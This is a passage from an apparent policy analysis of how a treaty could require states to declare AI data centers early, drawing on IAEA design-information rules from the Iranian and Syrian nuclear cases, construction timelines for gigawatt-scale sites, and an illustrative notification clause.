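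Only the fall of that government in December 2024 resolved the case. The new authorities let inspectors into the suspected sites, and excavators began to uncover the buried reactor. At a site Syria had never declared, inspectors saw workers dig up 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The reactor resembled one at Yongbyon in North Korea, and Syria had made the fuel for it in its own plant.

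Syria has now given the IAEA the missing design information for the reactor, the fuel plant and a fuel store, as the EU noted in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). Syria declared the reactor about nineteen years after it was destroyed. On September 9, 2026, the same day it reported Iran, the Board ended the Syrian case, and no member objected. The agency still describes the bombed building only as "very likely" a reactor, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). In *Syria*, Britain's statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) was firmer, saying "we now know" that the Assad government built one.

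The 2011 finding did not force Assad to do anything, but it may have helped his successors by giving them a definite list of failures to correct and a body that could declare them corrected. A government that inherited an undeclared data center might find a similar procedure useful.

### Silence as a breach

Outsiders first learned of Natanz from exiles and of Dair Alzour from an air strike, and Western intelligence services had found Fordow before Iran wrote to the IAEA about it. Code 3.1 did not lead the IAEA to any of these sites. It could only be used, once others knew about a site, to determine whether the government had broken the rules by not declaring it, and the answer depends on whether the original or modified version applied.

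| Site and year | Stage when it became known | Declaration overdue under the original rule? | Overdue under the modified rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2002 | Under construction | Iran could say no | Yes, but Iran had not yet accepted that rule |
| Dair Alzour, 2007 | Near completion, by Israel's account | Possibly, since Syria was already making fuel | Yes |
| Fordow, 2009 | Well advanced, no centrifuges | No | Yes |
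| Isfahan, 2025 | Already built, by Iran's account | Unclear, since nobody outside Iran knows when uranium was due | Yes, if Iran's account is true |

Natanz and Fordow make the most useful comparison because both were enrichment plants that Iran was still building when they became public. The IAEA could complain that Iran had not been open about Natanz, but not that building it had broken the rules. At Fordow, the agency could cite a duty that Iran had already failed to meet, even though the halls held no centrifuges or uranium. Inspectors were inside within about five weeks of Iran's letter, though probably as much because of the American, British and French announcement as because of Code 3.1.

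The Syrian case gives the modified rule only limited support. The reactor was nearly finished and fuel rods were on hand, so Syria might already have missed the original deadline, or might soon have done so. The modified rule would have made a large difference only if somebody had found the building two or three years earlier, when it was a concrete shell.

The modified code does not seem to have changed the mind of any government that wanted to hide a site. Iran may have planned Fordow while it formally accepted the rule, and Syria's obligations did not stop it from building. If the code had an effect, it was on projects that a government was willing to admit to but would have preferred to discuss later. The clearest example is the Arak reactor in 2003, which Iran reported at the planning stage, three months after agreeing to do so, whereas it had not reported Natanz.

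The results would likely be similar under an AI agreement. A state would probably declare the planned data centers it had no strong reason to conceal, but other states would still have to find the rest by other means.

### The states that comply without dispute

Governments that notify the IAEA on time leave almost no public record, because reports and votes result from disputes. The agency keeps design information confidential, so outsiders cannot look up when each state decided to build a reactor and when it told the agency.

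The IAEA's reports on Iran contain the best evidence of how other states treat the rule. In June 2026, the agency described Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in operation that is not implementing modified Code 3.1. That is consistent with the universal acceptance that Acton reported in 2009. Dozens of governments, many of them with reactors under construction at some point in those years, have apparently accepted the rule without publicly disputing it.

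However, this record leaves out some important cases. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so the agency is not implementing its agreement there and does not count the country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the five states whose nuclear weapons the treaty recognizes are under looser arrangements. A state may also implement the rule and still give some notices late. For example, it may hold that it has not "decided" until the financing is complete, and the IAEA might never object.

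Most of these governments also had little to lose by declaring early. A country that orders a power reactor usually announces it, holds hearings and signs a contract with a foreign supplier long before construction begins. Telling the IAEA at that stage takes only a letter. Large commercial data centers are similarly public in countries where developers seek publicity and investors, so routine compliance there would be unsurprising and would show little about whether the same governments would report a small, hardened cluster built for the army.

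Because every comparable country applies the modified code, the IAEA can describe Iran as the only exception, and the Board can treat its refusal as a departure from normal practice. But an AI agreement would probably begin with very few members that host frontier-scale clusters. If the United States or China stopped declaring its plans, the other would be almost the only state that could call that abnormal, and it would have its own reasons to stop.

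## How much warning each trigger gives, and what a workable rule would say

The Iranian and Syrian cases suggest that a duty to declare early matters most when someone finds a site before it is finished. How often that could happen with data centers depends on how long they take to build. Since 2025, companies have built several AI sites of about 1 gigawatt, and outside researchers have dated the main steps of their construction.

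### How long the largest sites took

Three Epoch AI logs of satellite images, permits and company statements cover much of this record: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (a campus in Indiana) and *Colossus 2*. Their power figures are for IT power, the power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, so a site with 1 gigawatt of total power has perhaps 770 megawatts for computing. The times below run from the first visible land clearing or, for the expansion, from the first visible foundations.

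| Site | Type | First large cluster running | About 1 GW of total power running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | New | 16 months (103 MW of IT power) | 29 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | New | 16 months (398 MW) | 25 months |
| New Carlisle, buildings 19 to 32 | Expansion | No estimate | 22 months, projected |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Reused building with additions | Under 8 months (239 MW) | Under 16 months |

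Reusing a building saved about half the time. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a similar comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 megawatts and other large clusters took about 15 months.

Expansions don't seem to go much faster than new sites. Epoch's figure of 22 months for New Carlisle assumes that the new buildings will take as long as the old ones did, so it isn't an independent measurement. At Abilene, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the developer Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they were still not online in June 2026. Epoch thinks they started in May.

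The start and end dates are all uncertain. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. The start date depends on what counts as construction. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start at New Carlisle to September 2024 and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch saw land clearing there in February 2024 and estimates that the same seven buildings took 16 months.

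Other sites have taken longer or are expected to. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated, partly from projections, that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that five more Stargate sites, which broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, will be complete at the end of 2028.

Schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Its later logs imply March for New Carlisle, sometime between April and June for Colossus 2, and November for Abilene. These are small errors for sites that were already under construction, and all three delays gave observers more time than they expected.

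### A 1-gigawatt site, worked through

How much warning is enough depends on what the finished site could do, and how fast. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- The site has 1 gigawatt of total power, and total power is 1.3 times IT power, Epoch's typical ratio. That leaves about 770 megawatts for computing.
- Each H100-equivalent needs 0.85 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI gives figures for late November 2026 that work out at 0.81 for Abilene, 0.84 for Colossus 2 and 1.27 for New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips.
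- An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use.
- The chips achieve half of that speed in practice.
- The owner uses the whole site for one training run.

The site then holds about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the length of a run is:

Time = operations in the run ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1,979 trillion × 0.5)

| Chips like those at | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
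|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1.27 kW | 610,000 | 28 minutes | 19 days |
| Abilene and Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 900,000 | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Shackelford County (planned) | 0.39 kW | 2,000,000 | 8 minutes | 6 days |

The last row uses the plan for another Stargate site in Texas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the site should hold 3.6 million H100-equivalents with 1,400 megawatts of IT power, probably using NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

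The middle site would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under 20 minutes, and the 2024 US proposal's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in about 31 hours. A treaty would have to specify the numerical precision of the operations as well as their number. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by the chip's 990 trillion operations per second at a higher precision than the table uses, and counting that way would double all the times shown.

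The weakest assumption is that a whole site is used for a single run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that owners can divide a site among many jobs and users. A run using a tenth of the middle site would take 129 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, but only about three hours to reach 10²⁴.

An owner can start using a site before all of it is built. Abilene's first building, with about 127,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ operations in nine days, and it was running 13 months before the last of the eight buildings. Inspectors would therefore have to be ready when the first building starts running. Measuring lead time to the date the site reaches a full gigawatt overstates how much warning they get.

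### What each trigger leaves time for

The next table uses the record to show how much warning each of the four triggers gives. For new sites it uses Abilene and New Carlisle, except in the rows for chips and computing, which use only Abilene, where the first racks of chips arrived in June 2025. For reused buildings it uses Colossus 2.

| Trigger | New site, to first building | New site, to about 1 GW | Reused building, to first cluster |
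|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 16 months or more | 25 to 29 months or more | 8 months or more |
| Start of construction | 16 months | 25 to 29 months | 8 months |
| Arrival of chips | 3 months | 17 months | Unknown, probably under 3 months |
| Start of computing | None | 13 months | None |

Inspectors need time for three jobs, and no one has yet done any of them at an AI data center under a treaty. The first visit is the quickest. IAEA inspectors entered Fordow about five weeks after Iran's letter, but they had trained staff and several governments were pressing for access. Installing monitors takes longer. Acton thought 180 days was too short for the IAEA to prepare safeguards at a nuclear plant, and an AI inspectorate would start with barely tested equipment. Negotiating over a site's size or location could take years and is only worth doing while the developer can still change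 the plans.

If notice came when the chips arrived, inspectors would have time to visit but probably not to set up monitoring before the first building starts operating. The two weeks' notice in the MIRI draft would add little without the inspectors' power to block a transfer. Notice when computing starts would come too late to serve as a warning, unless the owner had to wait for permission to start.

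Notice at the start of construction would give enough time for visits and monitoring at a new site. At a reused building, it would give about two months more than the 180 days that Acton criticized.

Requiring notification at the decision to build would add an uncertain amount of warning, because companies rarely publish the date of that decision. It would add the most for projects that wait for grid power. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell. A developer who signs for grid power and then waits might give treaty partners years of extra notice. A developer who buys gas turbines and starts building at once would give almost none, and inspectors worry most about that developer's site.

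For new sites, the arguments for requiring notice at the decision to build, rather than at groundbreaking, are mostly about negotiation. Reused buildings may involve no groundbreaking, so only the decision gives any real warning. Yet an early trigger helps least in these cases, unless the rule also sets a minimum interval between the notice and the first chips.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is the author's own illustration and does not come from any published proposal.

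> (1) Each Party shall notify the Agency of a covered site on its territory within 30 days after the first of these events: a company approves spending to build or convert the site; a company signs a contract for its main power supply or orders generators for it; a company applies for a permit to build it or to run generators there; or work on the ground begins. (2) A covered site is all the computing equipment that one company owns or operates within 10 kilometers, and the structures that house it, if the design would supply that equipment with at least 50 megawatts or hold at least 50,000 H100-equivalents, counting every phase the company plans for the next five years. (3) The notice shall give the location, the companies involved, the source of power, and the planned megawatts and opening date of each phase. (4) The Party shall update each notice every six months. It shall also report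 within 30 days any decision to add or cancel a phase, or to replace chips if that raises the site's computing capacity by more than a quarter. A notice lapses after two years without construction unless the Party renews it. (5) Nobody may install AI chips at a covered site until 180 days after the notice. (6) If the Agency asks about a site without a current notice, the Party shall answer within 10 days and admit inspectors within 30 days. Any AI chips at the site shall stay switched off until inspectors have compared the site with its plans.

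The agency would keep the notices confidential under rules like those of the OPCW. The main concern here is whether the rule's wording would work on real projects.

### When has a company decided?

A board's vote is the most natural meaning of "decision", but it is the hardest to check, because the minutes are private and boards often approve a budget for several sites or one phase at a time. A site may also involve several companies. Crusoe developed the Abilene site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and each presumably made its own decision. Paragraph 1 therefore counts approval by any company that commits money to a site.

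A signed power contract is a dated document that the utility also holds. At Abilene, though, the 200-megawatt substation serving the first two buildings dates from 2022, two years before land clearing began. A rule based only on the power contract might have required notice of a data center nobody had planned yet, or missed the project because it needed no new contract.

Permits have a public date, but they can come after work on the site has begun. Cleanview reports that Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt power plant at Abilene five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025. Texas approved the permit in six days. By then contractors had been clearing land for more than two months.

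None of the three events would reliably come first, and a company could delay any one of them. Listing all three and counting from the earliest would make it harder to put off a declaration. Under paragraph 1, the United States would have had to declare Abilene by the end of June 2024, a year before the first chips arrived and about 15 months before the first building was running.

The clause takes a similar approach to LaMonica McIver's disclosure bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, which defines a definitive step as an "overt, verifiable action" that shows a significant financial or legal commitment. The clause leaves out land options, which are on the bill's list, because developers buy many and use few. It also excludes applications to join a power queue, since developers may never build most of those projects.

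The clause still has a gap. A developer who owns an empty factory with a working power connection could order chips and cooling equipment before voting on anything, and claim they were stock for other sites. Paragraph 5 limits the damage by barring the developer from installing chips until 180 days after the notice. Under this rule, xAI, which chose its Colossus factory in March 2024, would have had to wait until September to install chips. It actually began training in July. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a delay costs about $45 million a month for every 100 megawatts. Developers would probably fight paragraph 5 harder than any other.

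### Megawatts, chips and the moratorium bill

A threshold in megawatts suits notice at the planning stage, because the developer knows the power supply years before it knows the chips. But the same threshold allows more computing power as chips improve. A site with 100 megawatts of total power would hold about 63,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of computing power to megawatts in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, 90,000 at today's usual ratio, and 200,000 at the ratio planned for Shackelford County.

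A chip threshold keeps its meaning as chips become more efficient, but whether a site will meet it is a guess until the chips are ordered. Paragraph 2 therefore covers any site that meets either the chip threshold or the megawatt threshold. At the ratio of Abilene and Colossus 2, 50,000 H100-equivalents need only about 43 megawatts of IT power, so a growing site would reach the chip threshold first. At New Carlisle's ratio they need about 64 megawatts, so the site would reach the megawatt threshold first. With the Shackelford chips they would need only about 20 megawatts, and the chip threshold would cover many sites that the megawatt threshold missed. That is still above the 10 megawatts or so at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites stop being reliable.

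Fifty thousand H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in 23 days and 10²⁷ in about eight months. This threshold would suit an agreement concerned with the largest runs. It would not suit the MIRI draft, which covers clusters of more than 16 chips. It would include most of the 99 sites that Epoch tracks. Because paragraph 2 doesn't consider what a facility is for, the threshold would also include big cloud facilities that do little AI work.

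The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a recent US Senate bill, tried to write such a test. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on communities. Companies would have strong reason to look for ways around the bill's definition, so it is a useful case for checking whether the drafting holds up.

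The definition has three parts. The buildings and equipment must be on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". One company, or companies under common control, must own or operate them. The facility must also be used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or else draw more than 20 megawatts and be designed either to cool the hardware with liquid or to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

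The "at scale" route would not work for early notice, because the term has no number attached and a half-built site is not yet used for anything. The power and design route would work, because an official can check both on the blueprints. It could still miss sites, since an owner could keep each air-cooled rack well under 20 kilowatts by putting only one eight-chip H100 server in it. New Carlisle, one of the largest AI sites in the world, relies on direct air-based cooling, so the liquid-cooling test might miss it, and detection would then depend on the rack test.

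"Otherwise connected" is the riskiest phrase. It could mean only a road or a shared power line, or it could include optical fiber, which would make a cloud company's data centers across the country one site. The question arises at Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes as a patchwork of weatherproof tents, rented space in shared facilities and ordinary data center buildings. The clause borrows Epoch's rule of thumb that the buildings of one data center are less than 10 kilometers apart. A company could evade that limit by putting two halves of a cluster 11 kilometers apart and linking them, so a final text might add the MIRI draft's test of whether fast connections let the chips work on one job.

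The bill handles ownership better. It counts affiliates, so a developer could not avoid its requirements by splitting a 190-megawatt campus among ten subsidiaries with 19 megawatts each. The clause should do the same, because the phrase "one company" in paragraph 2 would allow such a split.

### Expansions, conversions and cancelled plans

If each phase counted separately, a developer could keep building 40 megawatts at a time without giving notice. Paragraph 2 therefore adds up all the phases planned for five years. It would clearly have covered Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which the company has said will have 30 buildings and draw 2.2 gigawatts. A company that announced a smaller campus would have to revise its notice under paragraph 4 when it decided to expand.

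Plans for later phases often change. OpenAI intended to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 gigawatts of total power to 2.1 but dropped the plan in early 2026, and Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take 900 megawatts next door. Under the clause, the United States would have declared 2.1 gigawatts, then reported a cancellation, then declared a new phase with a new user. The declared total for the campus would have stayed about right, but a rival tracking OpenAI would have overestimated the company's capacity for a while.

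A pause is harder to record than a cancellation because work may resume. Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, yet Epoch now expects Fairwater to be the largest of all the planned sites, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. Deleting the phase from a list in 2025 would have been a mistake, so under the clause an entry lapses only after two years, and the state can renew it. Renewal also keeps real projects on the list while they wait four years for a grid connection. The agency could ask for evidence at each renewal, such as a deposit paid to the utility, to stop a government from keeping dozens of imaginary sites on its list as cover.

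Updates every six months might be too slow by themselves. In November 2026 Epoch raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which could reflect new equipment or better evidence. The duty to report each added phase within 30 days is meant to catch expansions between six-month updates.

Replacing chips could change a site more than any new building. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 megawatts. If its owner refitted it with chips as efficient as those planned for Shackelford County, and could cool them, the same power would support about 880,000. Paragraph 4 would require a report once the owner decided to refit. But ordering chips takes only about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so the agency would get less warning than for any kind of construction. The McIver bill also sensibly covers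 data centers that a company has "expanded, retrofitted, leased", but it leaves "materially modified" undefined. Paragraph 4's limit of a quarter is arbitrary, but it lets a company know whether it has to report.

### When a notice is missing

Most missed notices would probably happen because a company did not tell its government or a ministry was slow. A rule should make these mistakes easy to correct. Under paragraph 6, a government that receives a question has ten days to answer and could file the notice late. The penalty applies to the site, whose chips must stay off until inspectors have visited. That gives the developer, who has the information and bears the cost of the delay, a reason to make sure its government files on time.

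The Sanders bill shows how a government could obtain the information. It would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill also provides for quarterly public reports on every AI data center, covering energy use, the financial vehicles involved, and agreements on land and utilities. A host state without similar powers could sign the clause but be unable to comply with it.

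Paragraph 6 would do little against a government that was deliberately hiding a site. Such a government would not switch the chips off and might not admit inspectors. The clause would give treaty partners a clear breach with a date, but what they did next would depend on power and politics, as it did with Iran. To rule out arguments that Iran has used, the treaty should state that no party can suspend the annex on its own, and it should send disputes about the annex to arbitration within a fixed time.

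### Checking a declaration against permits and queues

An agency could use public records to look for the permits, power contracts and cleared land that each declared site ought to have, and to look for large sites that are missing from the state's list. The second check is more valuable, because a state has much more reason to omit a site than to invent one.

In May 2026 the developer of the New Carlisle campus applied for an air quality permit covering buildings 19 to 32, from which Epoch inferred that the campus would grow to 2.3 gigawatts of total power. If the United States had declared only the first 18 buildings, inspectors could have learned of the omission from the application about 22 months before Epoch expects the new buildings to run, and raised it while the ground was nearly bare.

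A site's size is harder to check than its existence. About one in five of Epoch's estimates of IT power are off by more than a factor of 1.4. If those errors split evenly between too high and too low, one in ten honestly declared sites would look more than 1.4 times as large as declared, which means roughly ten false alarms on a list of about a hundred sites. A mismatch should therefore prompt a question, and perhaps a new satellite image, but not an accusation.

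Connection queues would mainly help the host government, whose officials could compare each signed connection agreement above 50 megawatts with the notices developers had sent in. A treaty could require the host to give the agency those agreements for declared sites and for any undeclared site the agency asked about.

A site's absence from the grid connection queue doesn't rule out a planned data center, since at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants. For sites like these, the agency would look for the air permit, the pipeline or the turbines. If a state published none of its records, the agency would have only satellite images. In good weather, these would date the land clearing to within days, but they would not date the earlier decision to build.
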